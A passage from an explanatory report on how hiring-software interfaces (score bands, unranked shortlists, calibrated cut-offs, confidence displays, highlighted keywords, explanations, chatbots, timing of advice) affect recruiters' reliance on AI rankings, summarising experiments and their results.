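| Test reliability of 0.7 | 15.2 | about 24 |
| Correlation of 0.5 with performance, ratings with a reliability of 0.8 | 24.8 | about 83 |

A correlation of 0.5 is at the top of the range that Aguinis and colleagues consider typical for employment tests. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that when reliability is moderate to low, a band is likely to be wider than a standard deviation and to include much of the applicant pool, as the second row illustrates.

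Critics of the performance-based method argued that its wider bands make a test less useful. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) reply in *A Clarifying Note on Differences* that narrow bands exclude people who would have done the job just as well. Both points are right, and for a recruiter the choice depends on reading time. At three minutes per profile, a band of seven takes about 20 minutes to read, while a band of 83 takes more than four hours and has no order to show the recruiter where to start.

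Small score differences within a wide band still help predict performance. If AI scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, an applicant who scores 92 has about a 63% chance of outperforming one who scores 84. That is weak evidence for comparing two applicants, but a recruiter who can read only 20 of the 83 profiles would do better on average with the top 20 than with a random 20. A reasonable compromise is to shuffle applicants only within narrow bands and keep the bands in order.

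*The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) presents the views of proponents, critics and neutral observers on a form of banding meant to make the workforce more diverse. It does not settle whether bands change which profiles a recruiter opens.

### Why a short unranked list could beat a ranked one

The software can also narrow the field to a few applicants and let the recruiter choose among them. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) study this arrangement mathematically. An algorithm ranks n items and passes its top k to a person, who picks one. The algorithm decides alone if k is 1, and the person decides alone if k equals n. The aim is to pick the best item, but the algorithm's ranking and the person's are both imperfect estimates of the true order.

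In their main model, each party's ranking is a noisy copy of the true one. A ranking becomes less likely with every pair of items that it puts the wrong way round:

P(ranking) is proportional to e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

φ measures accuracy, and a higher value means fewer mistakes. Suppose that there are three applicants and that φ is 1 for both the AI and the recruiter. Either of them alone would put the best applicant first 66.5% of the time. Now the AI removes the applicant it ranks last, and the recruiter picks one of the other two without knowing which of them the AI prefers. The model gives this pair a 69.3% chance of choosing the best applicant. The AI sometimes removes a weaker applicant whom the recruiter would have picked, and the recruiter sometimes corrects the AI's order of the remaining two.

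Donahue and colleagues prove that passing on two items always helps in this model, however many items there are at the start, if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and form their rankings independently. The second condition fails if the person anchors on the algorithm's order, meaning that seeing the order pulls their own judgement towards it. The model represents this with a weight w between 0 and 1. In place of the number of pairs in the wrong order, it uses:

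(1 − w) × disagreements with the true order + w × disagreements with the algorithm's order

For the three applicants, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on the AI's order | Chance of choosing the best applicant |
|---|---|
| 0 (no anchoring) | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 (full anchoring) | 55.2% |
| AI alone, for comparison | 66.5% |

Giving the AI's order a weight of one quarter is already enough to remove the benefit of adding a recruiter. A fully anchored recruiter does worse than the AI because they treat its order as the truth but copy it imperfectly, which adds errors and no knowledge. Donahue and colleagues prove that with full anchoring, the recruiter and the AI together always do worse than the AI alone, however accurate each is, for any shortlist that leaves out at least one candidate. In their simulations with five items, partial anchoring left a benefit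 only when the weight was fairly small, the shortlist was short, or both.

This is the best theoretical argument for hiding the order of a shortlist, because a recruiter who sees three names without ranks has no order to anchor on. But the two judgements still won't be independent if both are based on the same misleading CV, which Donahue and colleagues mention as another way for the condition to fail.

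When an algorithm passes two of three items to a person, the person can gain from working with it even if it is moderately less accurate than they are. If the algorithm is more accurate, the pair beats it only when the gap is tiny. For values of φ up to 1, Donahue and colleagues establish a benefit only where the algorithm's φ is at most 1% higher than the person's. In this model, if an AI is much better than recruiters at spotting the best applicant, letting a recruiter choose between its top two would make the result worse. An employer may still have legal reasons to let a recruiter choose, and few employers can show that their AI is that much better.

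### Experiments in which AI narrows the options

In experiments with people, narrowing the options has worked better than this part of the model would lead us to expect. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a study in which 2,751 participants sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. A classifier narrowed the categories to a prediction set, which is a group of answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The set was larger when the classifier was less confident. Working alone, participants were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

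Some participants had to choose from the prediction set, while others could also select "Other" and name a category outside it. Those restricted to the set did better across the whole range of competitive settings, even though "Other" let people answer correctly when the set lacked the right category. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), this was because participants who could leave the set missed right answers inside it more often than they found right answers outside it.

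*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. Its 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire, choosing one burning tile at a time. An AI scored every available tile, and the screen faded out those that scored too far below the best one. Participants could choose only from the remaining tiles, without seeing how the AI ranked them.

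With this support, participants scored about 30% higher than those who played alone and over 2% higher than the AI. The AI was far better than the unaided players, so under Donahue and colleagues' model with a fixed k, even aided players would have little hope of beating it. One difference is that the number of options in the game varied. The player had little or no choice when one tile clearly stood out, but could use their own judgement when several were close.

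Neither experiment compared an unranked set with the same options in ranked order, so the gains could come entirely from removing bad options. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each member is, which may also matter. A recruiter who sees three names can't tell whether the AI rated them equally or rated one much higher.

Copying the strict version in hiring faces two obstacles. First, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that reviewers be able to disregard the system's output, so a screen that blocks every applicant outside the set would be hard to defend. It would also prevent a recruiter who had learned about the unreadable certificate from reaching the applicant at rank 140. Second, Straitouri and colleagues found the best cut-off by having people play many games and comparing their scores, but employers have no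 comparable score.

### A shortlist that contains enough suitable applicants

An employer who can't tune a shortlist by trial and error still has to decide how long it should be. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, set the length so that the list will contain a chosen number of suitable candidates on average. Their method works with any scoring model, but it needs records of past applicants with their scores and whether each was suitable. The software then looks for the highest cut-off score at which:

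share of past applicants who reached the cut-off and were suitable ≥ k/m + √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

Here k is the number of suitable applicants wanted, m is the size of the new pool, n is the number of past records, and α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The square root is a safety margin to account for the limited number of past records.

Suppose an employer wants five suitable people from 200 applicants, accepts a 10% risk and has 10,000 records. Five out of 200 (k/m) is 2.5% and the margin is 1.2%, so the employer must set the cut-off low enough that 3.7% of past applicants, or 7.4 per 200, were suitable and scored above it. With only 1,000 records, the margin grows to 3.9% and the employer has to aim for 12.7 suitable people per 200 to guarantee five. A less accurate model also makes the shortlist longer, because more unsuitable people score above the cut-off.

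The length of the shortlist reflects how far the recruiter can rely on the AI. The recruiter should read the whole list, because the guarantee covers the shortlist as a whole and no longer holds if they stop after the first ten of 30 names.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many pools. Wang and colleagues prove that no score-based method can guarantee the right shortlist for every pool unless the scores are each applicant's true probability of being suitable, which in general nobody can learn from data. Their proof uses two types of candidate. Suppose everyone of type A is suitable but only 5% of type B are, and an employer wants five suitable people from a pool of 100. A shortlist of five is enough if all 100 are type A, but the employer must shortlist everybody if all 100 are type B. A model that can't tell the types apart gives both pools the same scores, so a shortlist based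 on those scores will be badly wrong for at least one pool, even if the scores are correct on average.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee is weaker for a single pool. If an employer aims for an average of five suitable people and accepts a 10% risk for each of the two sources of chance, the formula does not guarantee even one suitable person in a particular pool. To guarantee at least five in that pool, the employer would have to aim for an average of 13.

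The researchers tested the method on US Census survey data by treating employed people as "suitable" and asking for five suitable people out of every 100. In 100 repetitions for each setting, their shortlists met the target at least as often as promised, while three common ways of using the scores without such a guarantee fell short. As the researchers made the model less accurate for ethnic minorities, the basic method shortlisted fewer of them. A second version sets a separate cut-off for each group and keeps adding people until it can guarantee enough suitable candidates from each. When the model is less accurate for minority applicants, the employer then has more applications to read, rather than those applicants losing their chance. Separate cut-offs might raise the same legal problem in the United States as within-group norming.

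No recruiters took part, so the test does not show what people do with such a shortlist. A bigger problem is that the method requires records of which past applicants were suitable, including the rejected ones, whose work the employer never saw. The employer could ask experts to rate a random sample of old applications, but the guarantee would then apply only to the experts' opinions of who was suitable.

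### Expected rank and a table of uncertain applicants

A cut-off of any kind still drops applicants whom the AI has misunderstood. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype for recruiters that brings some of these applicants back into view. Instead of one score per applicant, the prototype produces many. It repeatedly hides random parts of an applicant's data, rescores what is left, and draws from the resulting scores to simulate thousands of possible rankings. Counting how often an applicant lands at each rank gives a probability for that rank. The expected rank is the average:

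expected rank = sum over all ranks of (rank × probability of that rank)

Suppose Hugo is equally likely to be 3rd, 4th or 5th, and Ines is equally likely to be 1st or 20th. Hugo's expected rank is 4 and Ines's is 10.5. A list sorted by expected rank puts Hugo well ahead, although Ines has an even chance of being the best applicant. Under Weitzman's rule, that chance can be a reason to open her profile first. The prototype therefore adds a second table for applicants with uncertain ranks, and the recruiter can choose how many of these applicants to see.

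Nair and colleagues use entropy to choose who goes into the second table, but entropy ignores how far apart an applicant's possible ranks are. It rises with the number of ranks an applicant might take and with how evenly the probability is spread over them. Hugo has three equally likely ranks and Ines has two, so his entropy is higher (1.10 compared with 0.69), and he would enter the table of uncertain applicants before her. Yet the variance of the ranks, which the prototype also calculates, is 0.7 for Hugo and 90 for Ines. The two measures will usually agree better than this in a pool of 1,000, but variance seems the safer choice for deciding whose profile to review again.

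Nair and colleagues ran the prototype on 16 real job listings from a hiring platform, with 1,000 candidates and a shortlist of 50 for each. The ordinary ranking and the expected-rank ranking often put different candidates in the top 50. The two shortlists had about 13 names in common for the median job, 41 for one job, and none for another.

This could mean that the ordinary ranking is close to arbitrary, as Nair and colleagues interpret it. But some of the disagreement may come from hiding parts of the CV rather than from uncertainty about the applicants, because the model is then scoring different information. An applicant whose score depends on one essential licence will drop sharply whenever the software hides it, even if the AI had interpreted the licence correctly and given it appropriate weight.

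In a separate test with invented data, the researchers added random noise to scores whose true order they knew. Ranking by expected rank recovered that order better than ranking by a single noisy score. Averaging reduces random errors, but it would not help with a degree title that the software misreads the same way every time.

Nobody has yet tested whether the second table makes recruiters search differently. Nair and colleagues showed the design to a focus group of 30 people, including recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers. The participants were open to the idea but said recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. One worried that recruiters would read the second table as a list of doubtful candidates, when the doubt is about the AI. The researchers are considering merging the two tables for that reason. Merging them would remove the stigma, but each applicant the AI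 was unsure about would then need a note on what it could not judge. Without that note, recruiters would no longer know why the applicant was listed or what to check.

### A shortlist that the user builds

In the designs so far, the software decides what to group, hide or move. Recruiters can also do this themselves with a shortlist, where they save promising applicants while they continue to look. In *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2016) tested a shortlist with 60 people, mostly graduate students, who chose a film to watch with a friend. Each person made eight choices, each from a new collection of 1,030 films with recent, highly rated ones first. For four of the choices, the screen always showed a shortlist, which started empty.

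| Average per choice | With shortlist | Without shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Films displayed | 133.0 | 89.5 |
| Films opened for details | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Films displayed after the one they finally chose | 90.8 | 39.7 |
| Time taken | 174 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the choice, out of 5 | 4.29 | 4.15 |

With the shortlist, people looked at about 50% more films and kept looking for longer after finding the one they ended up choosing. The shortlist seems to have worked by sparing them the effort of remembering. Of the 30 people who used it first, two said they had taken the first film they thought was good, compared with 16 when the same people then chose without it. In Alvarez and colleagues' terms, the shortlist moved people from looking for the first option that was good enough towards looking for the best.

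The shortlist is the only design in this section for which an experiment shows a fuller search, and it doesn't change the ranking. It is less clear whether the extra search was worth the extra minute. Schnabel and colleagues write that people made better decisions, but their evidence is that people felt more satisfied, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with films they had not watched. With or without the shortlist, more than half of the final choices came from the first 5% of the films a person saw. People who used a shortlist may have looked further down the list and then chosen something near the top.

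Recruiters choosing several people might gain more from the shortlist tool, because they have more to remember and need to compare the people they have saved. They would also be choosing from a list ordered by AI, which participants in the film study were not. A fair test of the tool's effect on overreliance would have to start with an empty shortlist. If the software filled it with its own top five, the recruiter would again be deciding whether to remove preselected names.

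## Scores, explanations and layers of detail

Two dashboards can list the same applicants in the same order but show different things next to each name. One might show only a score of 40, while the other adds that the software couldn't read a certificate. That note gives the recruiter a reason to open the profile. The common formats differ in how much a recruiter can check without opening anything:

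| Display | What the recruiter can check on the screen | What they must open or ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | whether the list follows the scores | everything behind the number |
| Sub-scores | whether the parts fit together | the facts behind each part |
| Confidence display | where the AI is unsure | whether the doubt is justified |
| Highlighted keywords | the marked words in context | nothing, but they must read the unmarked text |
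| Explanation | whether the reason suits the job | whether the reason is true of the applicant |
| Details behind a click | only the summary | the details |
| Side-by-side comparison | how applicants differ on the fields shown | the original documents |
| Chat answer | whether the answer sounds plausible | its sources, and anyone it leaves out |

### One score or several

Suppose the software weights education at 50%, experience at 30% and languages at 20%. The applicant with the unreadable certificate gets 0 for education and 80 for each of the others:

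0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 40

Someone with 40 on all three parts also gets a total of 40. A recruiter who sees only the totals can't tell these applicants apart. A recruiter who sees the parts may wonder why a well-qualified applicant scored 0 for education. If the certificate should have earned 100, the correct total is 90.

Sub-scores expose an error only if it produces an odd pattern. If the software misread an applicant's three-month internship as five years of employment, the applicant would have a high score for experience, which would not look unusual.

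Recruiters may also be unable to resolve a contradiction they notice. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck examined dashboards that recruiting software companies advertise. On one, the top applicant had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the applicants below. The screen showed no explanation, so a recruiter could not tell whether this was a mistake or reflected another criterion.

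In Graz, people who saw three ratings opened about as many profiles and chose about as well as people who saw a single score. There is no good evidence yet that splitting a score into several ratings improves selection.

A recommendation can sway recruiters even when they can see the evidence against it. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) gave 694 French professionals who screen job applications a job description and two short CVs, one clearly less suitable than the other. Some participants got no advice, while others got a recommendation for one applicant, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from a fictional AI product that ranked applicants by how well they matched the job.

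| Advice | Participants who ranked the less suitable applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Human expert recommends the less suitable applicant | 40.0% |
| Algorithm recommends the less suitable applicant | 55.4% |

Recruiters rated the expert's advice as more trustworthy than the algorithm's, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, even when the advice was bad. But the algorithm's bad advice influenced them more than the expert's did. Compared with no advice, it raised the share who chose wrongly by about 20 percentage points. About 64% chose correctly without advice, so it misled roughly three in ten of those who would otherwise have been right. The algorithm's good advice had no significant effect on how recruiters rated the two applicants.

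Each recruiter saw only one source, so these results do not show that individual recruiters followed advice they distrusted. The advice also differed in format. The expert's opinion came as excerpts from phone conversations, while the algorithm gave a matching rate. The number itself may have persuaded recruiters, whatever its source. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also suggest that recruiters may have assumed the algorithm had detected something they had missed.

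The Graz researchers disagreed about whether experienced recruiters would rely on AI more or less than students. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters with more expertise were more likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice. I would not put much weight on this finding, because the paper's text describes an analysis of 156 people who saw bad advice, but its results table lists 287.

### Showing how sure the AI is

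A confidence display uses a number, a phrase or a colour to show how likely the AI's output is to be right. Recruiters can use it to decide where to look, but they still have to open more detail to find out whether the AI is wrong.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to compare pairs of cars using a search tool built on the language model GPT-3. In each pair, participants had to find the car with more cargo space relative to its length. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlighting, with the more probable measurements in green.

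The tool was usually right in the first two comparisons but often wrong in the third. In the third, 26% of participants who saw plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The colours worked by prompting people to search further. Some participants asked the tool for the whole comparison in a single query. With colours, 15 of 31 such participants asked a meaningful follow-up question in the third comparison, compared with 5 of 24 in the second, where the answers were mostly right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up in either comparison.

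The experiment tested the colours under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third comparison. Red therefore appeared mainly where there was an error, and asking again usually produced the right number. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car. Hiring software that misreads a degree title with high confidence could repeat the error when asked again.

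People may also respond to a confidence figure that contains no useful information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight factual claims. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use the AI's verdict or say they needed to do more research.

The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, but participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The study used only eight claims, so differences between them may explain some of this gap. Even so, before showing recruiters an AI's certainty, an employer should check that high certainty goes with fewer errors.

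### Highlighted keywords and marks

If software highlights the phrases in a CV that match the job, the recruiter can check those phrases quickly. But to find a qualification that the software failed to recognise, the recruiter has to read the unmarked text.

Research on medical images has tested whether people still do this. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a scan that might show disease. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked the eyes of untrained observers as they searched images for targets, with and without these marks. Observers looked at less of the image when it had marks. Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, reports that they found more of the marked targets but fewer of the unmarked ones, and that the gain and loss roughly cancelled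 out.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether this depends on how reliable the marks are. Their 163 participants looked for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls, on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. In the other two groups, a red circle appeared on every image with a T. The circle surrounded the T in 25% of these images for one group and 75% for the other, and surrounded an L in the rest.

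| Group | Found the T when the circle marked it | Found the T when the circle marked an L |
|---|---|---|
| Circle right 25% of the time | 84% | 62% |
| Circle right 75% of the time | 89% | 42% |
| No circles, for comparison | 63% of all Ts | 63% of all Ts |

The more reliable circle raised the overall share of Ts found from 63% to 78%. But when it was in the wrong place, people did much worse than with no circle. The less reliable circle caused no such harm, probably because people had learned not to depend on it. More reliable highlighting therefore helps more on average, but it also makes people more likely to miss things the software fails to mark.

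Marks don't always shorten the search. In a study of bowel scans, doctors noticed abnormal growths sooner with marks but spent longer interpreting the scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015). Marks can also affect judgement after a person has found the right place. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the image had an incorrect mark.

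Highlighting in CVs has had smaller effects. In five experiments, 1,403 students and HR employees screened applicants for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Each person read 16 two-page CVs and judged whether each applicant met a list of criteria. Half of the applicants did. Most participants also received advice on each CV, and 75% of it was right.

In two of the experiments, with 471 students in total, the researchers coloured the words and phrases that supposedly most influenced the AI's advice. They hoped this would help people notice bad advice, but it did not significantly reduce how often people followed such advice, whether they had 60 seconds per CV or unlimited time. Without the time limit, highlighting made people more likely to follow good advice. The researchers did not record which parts of the CVs people read, so these experiments can't show whether participants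 skipped the unmarked text.

### Explanations that people can check

The same series also tested a simpler explanation with 320 students. Next to the CV, a bar for each criterion showed how far the applicant met it. The bar was green if the criterion was fully met and red if not. This made it obvious that something was wrong when every bar was green but the AI called the applicant unsuitable. But the bars did not significantly improve decisions either.

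In all five experiments, people who received bad advice made worse decisions than people who received no advice. Good advice helped only slightly. HR employees followed bad advice about as often as students did. Across the experiments, participants followed bad advice in about a tenth of all their decisions. Since a quarter of the advice was bad, they followed roughly 40% of the bad advice. Some of these mistakes would have happened anyway, because people without advice were wrong about 30% of the time.

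Participants who saw the bars alongside bad advice were more confident in their decisions than participants who had no advice. The researchers suggest that the bars made errors easier to spot, which made people more confident about overriding the AI. But the bars did not lead to more correct decisions, so some people may have been more confident in wrong ones.

An explanation can also make a dashboard seem better without making it easier to understand. Kalff and Simbeck recreated one of the advertised dashboards and showed it to 410 HR managers in Germany. Each manager first saw the plain version and then a version with one of three additions:

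- **Important features** named the facts behind an applicant's rank, such as work experience.
- **"What if" statements** described what would change the rank, such as five more years of experience.
- **Ranking criteria** listed what the model looked for in general, such as an expected salary below €50,000.

All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The managers also judged five factual statements about what the dashboard showed, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The ranking criteria reduced the number of correct answers at every level of self-rated AI knowledge. Among managers with medium knowledge, for example, the average fell from 2.68 to 2.20. Guessing would have given an average of 1.67. A list of general criteria doesn't show how the model applied them to a particular applicant, and managers may have made assumptions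 about this.

The "what if" statements lowered the scores of managers who knew least about AI. Scores improved only among managers with high self-rated knowledge who saw the important features. Their average rose from 1.98 to 3.35, but they started lower than comparable managers in the other two groups (2.29 and 2.48), so part of the gain may be chance. The experiment measured how well managers understood the screen, not which applicants they would have chosen.

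An explanation may be more useful if it leads people to the evidence. Warren and colleagues showed each of the AI's verdicts on a page with buttons that opened two documents. A third of the participants saw only the verdict and its certainty. Another third also saw an explanation of the verdict, and the rest saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation pointed to specific passages in the documents.

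| What participants saw | Opened all the documents | Used a wrong verdict | Used a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 35.5% | 72.8% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 39.5% | 76.1% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 55% | 32.1% | 71.4% |

With explanations, people opened fewer documents but did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations seem to have saved them some reading without increasing overreliance, though the experiment could have missed a small increase. Participants could also ask for more research without having to do it, whereas a recruiter who wants to check an applicant has to spend the time.

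For hiring, this suggests quoting the part of the CV that a rating depends on. "Strong experience" gives the recruiter nothing to check, but "Five years' experience, based on: Intern, March to May" would let the recruiter see that the software had misread the internship. The software can't quote text that it couldn't read, so the dashboard would have to show that separately, as "certificate not readable".

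### Comparing applicants side by side

A side-by-side view gives each applicant a column and each requirement a row, so recruiters can quickly see who has a licence or speaks French. This could reduce the tendency Sanjurjo found to look too deeply into one option at a time. The Graz researchers recommended side-by-side charts, but there seems to be no experiment comparing them with separate profiles in AI-assisted hiring.

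A table that opens with the AI's top five applicants makes it easier to choose among those five but draws no attention to anyone else. The recruiter should therefore be able to add any applicant to it.

The table could also make an extraction error more convincing. If the software doesn't recognise "Magister", the applicant's education cell may be empty beside four that list degrees, which would look like a decisive difference to the recruiter. Showing the applicant's own wording in the cell would let the recruiter correct the mistake without opening the CV.

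### A chat answer in place of a dashboard

A recruiter could also ask a chatbot, "Which five applicants best meet the requirements?" The answer might contain five names with a reason for each. The other 195 applicants would not appear on the screen, so the recruiter would have to ask about them or open the list elsewhere.

In an earlier experiment with the same car task, Spatharioti and colleagues had 90 people use either a standard search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. People using the tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per comparison, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. When the tool was reliable, both groups chose about equally well. In the last comparison, the tool often reported a car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using the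 search engine.

Query records show that the tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer in the last comparison, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them asked again about the suspiciously small cargo space. On the simple measure, overreliance was 100%. The 24 users who chose correctly had not caught the error. They had all received correct information, often because they had phrased the question differently or asked for each measurement separately. Tool users and search engine users rated their results as equally reliable.

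Current chatbots are much more accurate than GPT-3.5 and often link to sources, so errors of this kind should be rarer. But links help only if people open them, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked on an AI's sources 10% to 28% of the time.

Summaries may also leave people knowing less about the options. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants, argues that people who learn from an AI's summary risk developing shallower knowledge than people who use web links, even when the core facts are the same. A recruiter who has read only a chatbot's summary of five applicants may therefore find it harder to notice that a sixth is better.

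In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard. They gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries three tasks using data from a simulated factory. Half used a dashboard with charts and filters, and half put questions to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had access to the same data.

| Task | Accuracy score: chat / dashboard | Average time: chat / dashboard |
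|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% / 86% | 81 / 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% / 83% | 209 / 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% / 50% | 380 / 339 seconds |

Chatbot users were clearly faster than dashboard users only in the easy task, which was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, though the paper contradicts itself on whether the gap in the easy task was significant. Managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding in every task, but this advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with complex decisions because it keeps many facts in view, whereas chat users have to remember or reread earlier answers. Practice could also explain the pattern, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and dashboard users may have needed the easy task to learn the interface.

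The researchers asked managers how willing they would be to act on the information. The two groups gave similar answers about acting on it alone or after a colleague's second opinion, but chatbot users were more willing to act on it after checking it with another analytical tool. The experiment did not measure overreliance, because the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers.

Choosing five people from 200 is more like the hard task than the easy one. A chatbot is probably best used for narrow questions, such as which applicants mention a nursing licence, while the full list stays on the screen and each answer links to the relevant line of the CV.

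### Details behind a click and two kinds of friction

Designers often show a short summary first and put the details behind a click, an approach called progressive disclosure. This keeps the screen manageable but makes checking more work. Some participants in Graz never went beyond the overview. In Fabris and colleagues' experiment, people chose lower-ranked applicants less often when profiles were collapsed.

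Having to click need not deter people from checking evidence if it is close by. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than clicked on links in the earlier studies. Warren and colleagues think this is partly because the documents opened on the same page instead of on another website, but they did not compare the two arrangements. Their participants may also have been more motivated to check because their task was to assess claims.

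Showing every detail makes a list slower to read. An extra detail that takes ten seconds to read adds 33 minutes across 200 entries, and a recruiter who doesn't read them all may miss an important one among the others.

The designer can avoid this by showing extra detail only where it might change the choice. In the earlier example, reading a profile was worthwhile for Greta only if it gained her more than two points of suitability. If a full reading takes three minutes, a ten-second check has to gain her only about 0.1 points. The average gain for the applicant at rank 6 was 1.15 points, too little to justify a full reading, but a quoted line from the CV would be well worth reading if it could settle the doubt in ten seconds. For the applicants at ranks 1 and 80, where the gain was 0.02 points, even ten seconds would be too long.

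Making it easier to inspect applicants is different from making it harder to accept the AI's choice. A designer can do either without the other:

| | One click accepts the AI's shortlist | The recruiter must take an extra step before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubtful details are visible in the list** | The recruiter can see the unread certificate but may ignore it | The recruiter sees the problem and has a reason to deal with it |
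| **Doubtful details are several clicks away** | Accepting takes much less work than checking | The recruiter may complete the step using only the score |

These are predictions, since none of the experiments above varied both kinds of friction. They suggest that adding clicks throughout a dashboard to slow recruiters down could backfire, because it would also discourage them from opening profiles. Any extra effort belongs at the point where the recruiter accepts the shortlist, where designers use cognitive forcing.

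## When the advice appears and how directive it is

Recruiters who see the AI's ranking first read every profile knowing where the AI placed that applicant, while those who see it last have already formed a view and can use the ranking as a second opinion. The designer chooses both this timing and how directive the advice is. The AI might name the person to invite, suggest several people to consider, or only present evidence.

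### Before, during or after the recruiter's own review

Showing the ranking first saves the most time, because the recruiter can skip the profiles at the bottom, but it also carries the greatest risk of anchoring. Showing it last protects the recruiter's first judgement only if they have already read the profiles, and reading 200 takes ten hours. The dashboard can also give advice during the review, for example by showing each applicant's score after the recruiter has rated that person, or only when the recruiter clicks a button.

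With a long list, the designer could split the process. The AI picks 20 applicants and shows them unranked, the recruiter reads their applications and selects five, and then the scores appear. This avoids anchoring, but timing only makes a difference for applicants whose applications the recruiter reads, and the recruiter still never sees the applicant with the unreadable certificate at rank 140.

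Asking for a first choice also gives the employer the record that an ordinary dashboard lacks, of whom the recruiter would have chosen alone.

### A hiring experiment in which the AI was always right

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested the timing of advice with 122 participants, most of them students, who imagined they were hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five tasks, participants could listen to six applicants introduce themselves in recordings of about a minute, and then chose one to hire.

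Two of the three groups saw a ranking, supposedly made by an AI, that sorted the six applicants by how well they fitted the job, with two each in categories A, B and C. One group (36 people) saw it before the recordings. Another (44 people) saw it after making a first choice, which they could then change. The third group (42 people) never saw it.

| | No ranking | Ranking before | Ranking after |
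|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an A applicant, first task | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Chose an A applicant, first three tasks | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Chose an A applicant, last task | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 347 seconds | 346 seconds | 363 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the choice, out of 7 | 5.72 | 5.76 | 5.99 |
| Belief in own ability to select staff, before and after the tasks, out of 7 | 4.62 → 5.07 | 4.44 → 4.78 | 4.61 → 5.30 |

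People who saw the ranking after their first choice were significantly more satisfied with their decisions. Their self-efficacy (belief in their own ability) also rose more than in the other groups. Neither timing significantly improved the choices or saved time.

The ranking may have helped in the first task, where the difference came close to significance (p = 0.08). But participants learned quickly, and by the fourth task nearly everyone chose an A applicant with or without help, which left the ranking almost no room to improve their choices. The lack of a time saving is also weak evidence about real hiring, because participants had no deadline and only six short recordings to hear.

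The experiment could not measure overreliance because the ranking was never wrong. Langer and colleagues had written the introductions to fit the three categories and checked them with 25 other people. The researchers could still observe underreliance. Participants picked a B or C applicant in about 12% of decisions when the correct ranking came first, and in about 11% when it came afterwards.

In the group that saw the ranking after making a first choice, the ranking confirmed 84% of first choices, and 89% of final choices were A applicants. If "confirmed" means that the first choice was an A applicant, people switched in only about a third of the cases where the ranking contradicted their first choice.

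Langer and colleagues suggest that the confirmations may explain the higher satisfaction, since most participants learned that the system agreed with them. A less accurate AI would contradict some good choices, and the benefit might disappear. Agreement also wouldn't justify confidence if the recruiter and the AI had both overlooked the same internship dates.

### When the second opinion isn't independent

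*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two orders using an AI that could be wrong. In the trial, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have far surpassed. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first wrote down their answers, then gave them to the AI along with the case, and could revise them after reading its response.

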